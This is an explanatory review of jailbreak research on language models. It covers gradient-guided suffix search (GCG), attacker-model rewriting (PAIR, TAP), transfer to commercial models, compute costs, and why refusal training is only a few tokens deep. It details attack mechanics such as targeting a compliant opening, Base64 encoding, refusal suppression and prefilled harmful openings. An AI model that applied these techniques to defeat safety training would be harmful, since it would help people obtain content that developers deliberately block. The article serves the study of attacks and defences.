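# Why Jailbreak Prompts Still Work on Frontier Language Models: Discrete Attacks, the Cost of Adversarial Training, and the Evidence on Defences

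## What is a discrete adversarial prompt?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A discrete adversarial prompt is a jailbreak made of text, rather than a change to the numbers inside the model, so anyone can type or paste one into a chat window. Some of these prompts read as ordinary language, such as a story or an oddly worded question. Others end in apparent gibberish that a computer program found by search. Research on these prompts is part of adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security that looks for inputs on which machine-learning systems fail.

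### Tokens, embeddings and refusal

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, all from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often thousands of them) learned in training. It does arithmetic on these numbers to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

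The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it: P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), and so on. A change anywhere in the prompt changes every factor, and attackers look for changes that make the answer they want more probable.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This training gives it no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, so developers add that tendency afterwards. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) name three common methods in *HarmBench*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model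 and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses an AI system instead of people to compare the answers. If the preferred reply to a request for malware is a polite refusal, the model learns to politely refuse similar requests.

Training makes a refusal such as "I can't help with that" very likely after a harmful request and a compliant answer very unlikely, but the model can still produce the compliant answer. Many developers therefore add safeguard classifiers, which are separate systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs and can block an exchange.

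### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a jailbreak as successful if the model's answer fulfils a harmful request that the model would have refused. The attacker transforms the request into a different prompt, and the model answers that prompt. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then checks the answer against the original request. The judge does not look at the transformed prompt, because it may hide what the attacker wanted. If the model answers the transformed prompt but gives the attacker nothing useful, the jailbreak has not succeeded.

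A jailbreak comes from a user who wants something the developer has ruled out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. The user is often the victim of these attacks.

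### Token-level, prompt-level and continuous attacks

An attacker might try several ways to get a pancake recipe from a cookery assistant trained never to reveal one. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on training models against attacks, treats them all as versions of one problem, in which the attacker chooses the x′ that maximises log P(ŷ | x′) from a permitted set of inputs, where ŷ is the answer the attacker wants. The attacks differ in which inputs are permitted.

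In a token-level attack, the set usually contains the original request followed by any k tokens from the vocabulary. The attacker keeps "How do I make pancakes?" and adds a suffix such as "lamp ; Tuesday oboe" (an invented string that does nothing). A program then swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that make the recipe more probable. The suffix doesn't have to mean anything, because the program judges it only by its effect on the probabilities. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose which swaps to try.

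Prompt-level attacks search among rewordings of the request. "What did your grandmother whisk together on Sunday mornings?" asks for much the same information and reads as normal English. A person can write these prompts, or a second language model can generate them, using each refusal to write the next.

A continuous attack keeps the words of a prompt the same but shifts their embeddings by a small amount δ, whose size may not exceed a limit ε. The request still reads "pancakes", but one number in the embedding of that word moves from, say, 0.31 to 0.33 and another from −0.12 to −0.15. The shifted embedding generally matches no token, because the vocabulary occupies only a finite set of points in a space of thousands of dimensions. Somebody who can only send text to a model therefore cannot carry out a continuous attack. Researchers use these attacks mainly because they are quick to compute,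 which makes them useful for adversarial training, where a model is trained on attacks against it so that it learns to refuse them.

Most published jailbreaks are prompt-level. Of the 34 attacks from 2023 to 2025 that Xu and colleagues tabulate, 23 work only at the prompt level, eight work only at the token level, and three combine the two.

### What the attacker knows and can change

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. A gradient measures how much a tiny change to each number in the input would raise or lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, as a customer of a commercial chatbot does. All 23 prompt-level attacks in the survey need only black-box access.

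In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) further divide black-box access into services that return probabilities along with the text and services that return only the text. Two refusals may read the same even though the model was closer to complying in one of them, and an attacker searching for a prompt can tell which only from the probabilities. A black-box attacker can also work around the lack of gradients by developing the prompt on an open model and then sending the finished text to the closed one.

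Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed beforehand, such as a published list of prompts that worked on last year's models. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target or its defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks can show whether a defence is robust. They take this standard from computer security, where analysts assume an attacker who knows how the system works and has ample computing power. Their argument is convincing at least for static lists, because a developer can train a model to refuse every prompt on a known list, and a perfect score on that list is then little evidence that the model will refuse new prompts.

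### How researchers count successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. Mazeika and colleagues write it for a single harmful behaviour y. An attack produces N test prompts x₁ to x_N, the model f completes each one, and a classifier c returns 1 if the completion shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

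ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Averaging over many behaviours gives the single percentage that papers report, and that percentage is only as good as the judge behind it.

Measuring ASR with only one attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker who fails with one method will try another. *MIXAT* therefore introduced the at-least-one ASR (ALO-ASR), the share of requests on which at least one attack in a given set succeeds. Two attacks with an ASR of 30% each can have an ALO-ASR anywhere from 30%, if they succeed on the same requests, to 60%, if they succeed on entirely different ones.

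A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as a suffix that a user can add to any question. Studies set different thresholds for "most". Vassilev and colleagues call an attack transferable only if it also works on models other than the one the attacker used to find it. A suffix can be universal without being transferable, or transferable without being universal.

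Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same requests, and before 2024 they seldom did. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups in earlier work, so they built HarmBench, which has become a common test set for jailbreak research. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 combine text with an image. The text behaviours comprise 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that refer to an accompanying passage. The researchers condensed the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into a guide, then drafted behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms, in areas from cybercrime to harassment. They set aside 100 behaviours for development and kept 410 for testing, and they ask others not to tune attacks or defences on the test set.

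### From altered images to transferable suffixes

Research on adversarial attacks began with images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that a change to an image so slight that a person would hardly notice it could make a neural network misclassify the image. The paper called such inputs adversarial examples. In one set of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, every altered copy was classified as "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images almost unreadable still left about half of them correctly classified, while an optimised change roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

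A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. Raising each input that has a positive weight by a tiny ε, and lowering each input that has a negative weight by ε, increases the sum by ε × m × n, because every change adds to it. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 input values, so the total increase can be large even when ε is too small for the eye to detect.

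The same reasoning led to a very fast attack, which computes one gradient and then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way. After adversarial training on continually generated new examples, the error rate fell to 17.9%. The defence was practical because generating each example took little more computation than one gradient.

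Text does not allow such small changes. A pixel's brightness can go from 120 to 121, but an attacker can only change a token by replacing it with a different one, which moves the embedding to a distant point. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it is at best a rough guide to the effect of a replacement. Trying every possible suffix is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Testing a billion per second would take about 10^81 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

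Even so, a search can succeed after examining a minute fraction of those possibilities. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and used it to optimise a single 20-token suffix on 25 harmful requests at once. With the open model Vicuna-7B, the suffix worked on 98% of 100 requests not used in the search. A separate run on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse, produced a suffix that worked on 84%, so both suffixes were universal in the sense defined above.

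More surprisingly, suffixes that the researchers optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, transferred to commercial models whose weights they could not see. The table gives the ASR over 388 harmful requests, in per cent. The last column counts a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

| Model, as tested in 2023 | Request alone | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one suffix |
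|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The PaLM 2 figures somewhat favour the attack, because the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt from that model and counted the best one. The attack almost always failed on Claude 2, so transfer was not guaranteed. But in 2023, a string computed on a freely downloadable model could jailbreak several of the leading commercial models, and the attacker only needed to be able to send them text.

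Later work found that transfer is uneven. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others. Suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than in the other direction. Transfer from small open models to frontier models now looks much harder. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks optimised on open models with about four billion parameters did not transfer to GPT-5. These attacks were prompt injections, which had to make an agent carry out a specific action, and that is probably harder than eliciting a harmful answer. The result is a reason to doubt that the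 2023 transfer rates still hold, but the study did not measure jailbreak transfer.

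## How is such a prompt found, and what does the search cost?

GCG can find a working suffix after testing a few hundred thousand of the roughly 10^90 possible ones. The search starts from a suffix that has no effect and changes one token at a time. It therefore needs a score that can measure progress while the model is still refusing, and a way to guess which changes will improve that score without much computation.

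### Scoring a suffix that does not work yet

The score is a loss, a number that the search tries to make small. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen opening y*:

L(x) = −log P(y* | x)

For the cookery assistant, y* might be "Sure, here is how to make pancakes". Suppose the assistant gives this opening a probability of one in a million, which makes the loss 13.8. A swap that raises the probability to one in ten thousand lowers the loss to 9.2, even though a user would see a refusal both times.

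An attacker who targets the opening of the answer, rather than a full recipe, does not need to know a recipe in advance, and any acceptable one will do. This works because language models tend to keep complying once they have begun. The opening also has to repeat the request. If the search aimed only at "Sure", it might find a suffix that tells the model to ignore the request and tell a joke instead, so the model would say "Sure" but give no recipe. Even with the longer opening, a low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer, so a judge still has to read the model's output.

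### Why the gradient only makes a shortlist

A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 640,000 single-token swaps. Computing the exact loss after one swap takes a forward pass, one run of the model over the prompt and the target opening. Testing every swap would take 640,000 forward passes for a single step of the search.

GCG cuts this number with the gradient. Inside the model, a token starts as a list of 32,000 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 that selects the token's embedding. A backward pass, which costs about twice as much as a forward pass, computes how fast the loss would change if each of those numbers changed. Write g(i, b) for that rate at position i and token b. Replacing token a with token b at position i then changes the loss by approximately

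g(i, b) − g(i, a)

and one backward pass supplies this estimate for all 640,000 swaps.

The estimate can be badly wrong because a swap is never a tiny change, and the slope of the loss may change several times between the old token and the new one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position, draws 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, computes the exact loss for each, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. It then computes a new gradient and repeats the process, for 500 steps in a standard run.

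Both the exact tests and the freedom to change any position seem to matter. On an especially hard task, in which the attacker must make Vicuna-7B output one exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings. AutoPrompt, an older method that also tests swaps exactly but chooses a single position before each step, succeeded on 25%. PEZ and GBDA, which follow gradients through a continuous version of the problem, succeeded on none. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57%, AutoPrompt on 3%, and the other two on none.

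GCG can still get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves, because it always takes the best swap available. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) let the search occasionally accept a slightly worse suffix. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Other researchers have published many variants of GCG, and AI agents have designed some newer ones.

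To make a suffix universal, the program adds up the losses for several requests and looks for swaps that lower the total. It begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on those it already has. Adding up the losses of several models too makes the suffix more likely to work on other models.

### What one suffix costs

A model with N parameters does about 2N arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. A forward pass over L tokens therefore takes about 2NL floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a sequence of 100 tokens, that is

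2 × (7 × 10^9) × 100 = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs

A standard GCG run makes 500 × 512 = 256,000 of these passes to test candidates selected using the gradient. They take about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOPs for one suffix, and the 500 gradient computations add less than 1%.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that each run took 1.8 hours and used 72 gigabytes of memory on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is a modest amount of computing for one suffix but a heavy load for thousands. An attacker can reuse a universal suffix across many requests, but must repeat the search to get a separate suffix for each one.

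### Letting another model do the rewriting

Chao and colleagues wanted an attack that needed no gradients and fewer trials. In their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker language model receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt for the target model. The target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacker gets back its prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. They ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each at most three rounds long, so no harmful goal took more than 90 queries.

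With the open model Mixtral as attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-13B, at an average of ten queries per success. Each success took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. PAIR also worked on models whose weights the researchers did not have, succeeding on 48% of requests to a GPT-4 version from January 2024, 51% to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 73% to Gemini Pro. It did poorly against Llama-2 (4%), Claude Instant 1.2 (3%) and Claude 2.1 (0%). Most successes came in the first or second round, so trying many different openings helped more than persisting with one.

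Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the conversation into a branching search called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). At each round the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model throws out those that have wandered off the subject, the target answers the rest, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. On 50 requests, TAP outdid PAIR against most targets and usually needed fewer queries:

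| Target | TAP: success rate, mean queries | PAIR: success rate, mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 90%, 28.8 | 60%, 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 version) | 84%, 22.5 | 44%, 47.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 94%, 16.2 | 78%, 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024 version) | 60%, 116.2 | 24%, 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4%, 66.4 | 0%, 60.0 |

TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% without branching. Without pruning, it fell only to 72%, but the number of queries more than doubled.

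Llama-2 is the exception. Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG on this model, so its compute-heavy search succeeded where rewriting almost never did. That advantage is uncertain, however, because Chao and colleagues measured only 2% for GCG on Llama-2, using different requests and a different judge.

GCG uses 256,000 queries and TAP uses 30, but a fair comparison needs a common unit because the queries are of different kinds. A GCG query is one pass over about 100 tokens, while a TAP query makes the target write a whole answer. TAP's count also leaves out all the work of the attacker and evaluator models.

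### Counting operations instead of queries

In *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June 2026, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues use FLOPs as that unit. They argue that a success rate at a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how much effort an attack took. With ten attempts allowed, a model that complies on the first and a model that complies on the tenth both score 100%. Cryptographers instead ask how much computation an attacker needs to break a system, and the paper applies the same question to jailbreaks.

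The researchers ran three attacks. The cheapest, JailBroken, wraps the request in a template picked at random from a set of eight. One step costs one answer from the target and one reading by the judge:

2 × N_target × L_answer + 2 × N_judge × L_judge

PAIR adds the attacker model's own computation, 2 × N_attacker × L_attacker. GCG instead adds 128 candidate passes and a gradient, which the researchers price at three passes:

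(128 + 3) × 2 × N_target × L_prompt

They then let each attack run for up to ten steps. For every budget, they recorded the risk (the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded by then) and the average FLOPs spent per request. The risk-compute curve plots risk against average FLOPs. A steep curve means that the attack gets many harmful answers with little computation. The main summary figure is the compute at which the risk first reaches 50%.

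All ten models were open: four training stages of Tulu 3 8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-4B with and without extra safety training, and Qwen3-8B as the target of a transfer test. The table gives results for nine of them on 200 HarmBench requests, averaged over ten random seeds. Each cell shows the teraFLOPs (10^12 FLOPs) needed to reach 50% risk, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

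| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference optimisation | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final model | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
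| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

As model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that scale protects against attacks that need a lot of compute, but hardly at all against those that need little. The success rates support this conclusion, since GCG's fell from 99% to 73% and that of templates only from 99% to 94%.

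The 20-fold figure overstates how much harder the larger model is to jailbreak, though. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, so every GCG pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute, and most of the increase would have appeared even if the model had been no harder to jailbreak. A template step, by contrast, consists mainly of one pass through the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that is the same for every target. The absolute totals also look too low, so the rankings deserve more weight. At the judge's reported input length, a single verdict should take about 30 teraFLOPs, which is more than the 8.2 listed in total for templates against the smallest model.

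Tan and colleagues also found that GCG was weaker on larger models. It succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B, as scored by GPT-4o. These models come from three developers with different safety training, so size may not be the reason. The attack was also light, with 200 steps of 100 candidates.

**Training stage.** Developers usually release the last checkpoint of a training pipeline, but the most robust version of Tulu 3 was an earlier one that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation then made all three attacks more successful. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, raised the success rate of templates from 67% to 90%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained few adversarial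 prompts and that rewards for correct answers did not reinforce refusals.

Earlier work found the opposite pattern. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, compared 13 open models and found that those aligned by preference optimisation were extremely hard to jailbreak with suffixes, even when the search ran directly on them, while those aligned by fine-tuning alone were easy. The Tulu comparison has the advantage of following a single model through its training, but it covers only one pipeline. The results most likely differ because the content of the training data matters more than which alignment method was used.

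Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. That training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and barely changed the rate for templates, but GCG's success rate nearly doubled, from 36% to 67%. The proposed explanation is that the safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language, and GCG's token sequences look nothing like them. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it left the model more vulnerable to it.

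Safety training also protected against some kinds of request more than others. With template attacks, breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, attacks produced more risk per FLOP on the safety-trained model than on the original.

The researchers repeated everything on 100 requests from a second test set, JailbreakBench, and the models ranked in almost the same order. Some requests appear in both sets, so the two results are not fully independent.

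The small search budget is the first of two features that limit what the study can show about strong attackers. Ten steps of 128 candidates make 1,280 passes, or 1/200 of a standard GCG run. GCG changes one token per step, so at least half of the 20-token suffix is unchanged when the search stops. "Not reached" therefore means only that ten steps were too few.

The second is the judge, which read the attacker's rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In the paper's example of PAIR, the attacker model starts with a request about downloading pirated files and after ten steps asks how to share open-source software. The target gives a harmless answer, which the judge counts as a jailbreak. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, this is a failure because the answer does not fulfil the original request. The paper does not estimate how often this happened, but it can only have inflated PAIR's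 success rates.

Nor do FLOPs include human labour, which any estimate of the cost of breaking a commercial system has to count.

### Do suffixes still transfer to closed models?

When a suffix made on a small open model transfers to a closed one, the attacker needs compute only for passes through the small model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B standing in for a closed model. The suffixes worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and the success rate levelled off after the first few steps. The paper is inconsistent about which model the suffixes came from. It is Tulu 3 8B after preference optimisation in the description of the models, but Qwen2.5-0.5B in the tables, figures and discussion of results. Qwen2.5-0.5B is more likely. The attack would then need less compute, but the result would be less general because the source and target models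 would come from the same developer.

The 2023 success rates against closed models did not last. Chao and colleagues tried GCG prompts found on Vicuna against a GPT-4 version released in January 2024, and 4% worked. Mehrotra and colleagues got none of 50 to work on GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. Later results vary more. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 17% on GPT-4, and *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports 31% on GPT-4.1 but nothing on GPT-5.

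| Study | Closed model | Success rate of GCG suffixes from open models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (March 2023 versions) | 47.4, 29.1 |
| Chao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 | 57, 4, 4, 0 |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 15.5, 17.0 |
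| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 31.3, 0.0 |
| Hofer and colleagues (prompt injection) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | under 2, under 2, up to 7.7 |

The rows do not show a clean trend over time because the attacks were produced differently. The 2023 suffixes came from a search over 25 requests and several models at once, which makes transfer to other models more likely, whereas Chao and colleagues reused prompts that had worked on Vicuna alone. GPT-4.1 complied with 31% of the requests with the suffix and 16% without it, so the suffix roughly doubled the rate.

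The zero on GPT-5 reflects the model and a content filter together. The researchers used the model through Microsoft's Azure platform with its filter on, and the filter blocked some answers that the model had begun to write. PAIR and TAP, at 41% and 43% on GPT-4.1, also dropped to zero on GPT-5, although the paper's new attack still succeeded on some requests. Hofer and colleagues' low figures are for prompt injection, so neither study isolates GPT-5's own resistance to jailbreak suffixes.

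Several papers from 2026 report that suffixes still transfer well. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), an improved search on Vicuna-7B produced a universal suffix that worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models stayed low. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes that worked on three open models, then samples new ones from it. The new suffixes succeeded on at least 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper also reports transfer to GPT-4o. The strongest evidence of transfer comes from *SlotGCG* (2026), which also optimises where in the prompt the extra tokens go. It reports success rates comparable to or higher than those reported in 2023, on targets including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

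Most of these successes are on old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023 and was an easy target even then. The results suggest that transfer depends at least as much on the target as on the search, and that it has become rare on models of the GPT-5 generation but has not disappeared everywhere. All the targets are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

Readable prompts have generally transferred better. When Chao and colleagues sent PAIR's successful Vicuna prompts to GPT-4, 27% worked, compared with 4% of GCG's. They attribute this to the prompts' meaning: models learn from similar text, so a misleading story that works on one has a fair chance of working on another. Of 45 TAP prompts that had worked on GPT-4, 31 also worked on GPT-4o, but only five worked on Claude 3 Opus. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also found a gap between developers. It took 40 simulated conversations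 that had fully succeeded on the open model GPT-OSS-120B and replayed them word for word on closed models. Seven (17.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and six (15%) on Claude Sonnet 4.6, far fewer than on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

Gibberish suffixes may have transferred in 2023 partly because the models were related. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why its suffixes did so well against OpenAI's models. Adding the Guanaco models to the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Transfer improved during the first half of a 500-step run and then declined while the loss on the source models kept falling, which suggests that the suffix was adapting to quirks of those models. Hofer and colleagues saw a similar family effect in 2026. Suffixes from Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 30% of the time on much larger Qwen3 models and mostly failed outside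 that family.

Ball and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activations. They calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Suffixes that pushed the activations further back along this direction were more likely to work on requests and models they had not been optimised for. Requests that activated the direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Across 990,000 combinations per model, the similarity in meaning between two requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

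## Why does safety training leave such prompts to be found?

Searches such as GCG succeed because safety training leaves many jailbreak prompts to be found. Some explanations for this concern the training data, and others how the trained model computes a refusal. Most of these explanations are compatible, but they suggest different kinds of extra training.

### Conflicting goals and narrow safety data

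Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes. They call the first competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions, as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. If the model obeys a harmless-looking instruction about how to begin its answer, a refusal may become an implausible way to continue. Part of the conflict lies in the training objective itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly maximises

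average reward − β × D_KL(trained model ‖ original model)

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the model fluent, but it also holds it close to a model that never learned to refuse.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its skills from an enormous body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so its refusal training doesn't cover some of its skills. For example, GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols, but its safety training probably contained few harmful requests in that form.

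Wei and colleagues tested about 30 techniques on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both from spring 2023, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. For two techniques they also ran a control with altered wording. Telling GPT-4 not to use common refusal phrases produced harmful answers to eight requests, while encouraging those phrases produced none. Telling it to start with a compliant opening worked on seven requests and telling it to start with a neutral greeting worked on two, a difference that could be due to chance. Base64 encoding worked on about a third of requests to each model, but on only 3% of requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model could not decode them. The ability to read Base64 had created a new weakness, which is why Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem.

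Three techniques that worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests to Claude v1.3 when used alone worked on 66% when combined. That is more than the sum of the three, so the combination must have worked on some requests where each technique alone failed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a combination can succeed because it is less like anything in the safety training than its parts are.

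Training against one kind of attack did not protect Claude v1.3 against others. Three of four popular role-play prompts never worked on it, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. The model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that Anthropic had trained against the format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one technique worked.

Both causes are easier to recognise after a jailbreak than to use in predicting one. The researchers could not inspect either company's training data, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. Gibberish suffixes are also hard to explain by mismatched generalisation. A random string is about as unlike the safety data as an optimised one, but models usually still refuse when a random string follows the request.

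### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at the answer instead of the prompt. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x can be split after the first token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model then refuses nearly every plain harmful request, but if anything gets the first harmful token into place, the rest of the harmful response is as likely as it was before safety training. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

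The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When researchers wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of each answer and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that learned only to open with an apology would therefore look safe in an ordinary test. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to the same requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

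The researchers next ran prepared harmful answers through the base and safety-trained versions of each model and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at every token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the examples don't show how to recover from a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses this shortcut mathematically. It assumes that a base model tends to continue in the direction set by its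 first tokens, so training only needs to change those tokens to make the model refuse.

To test whether depth matters, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. About half the time, the training response was a plain refusal. Otherwise, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training, in per cent.

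| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Sampling with varied settings, 330 requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
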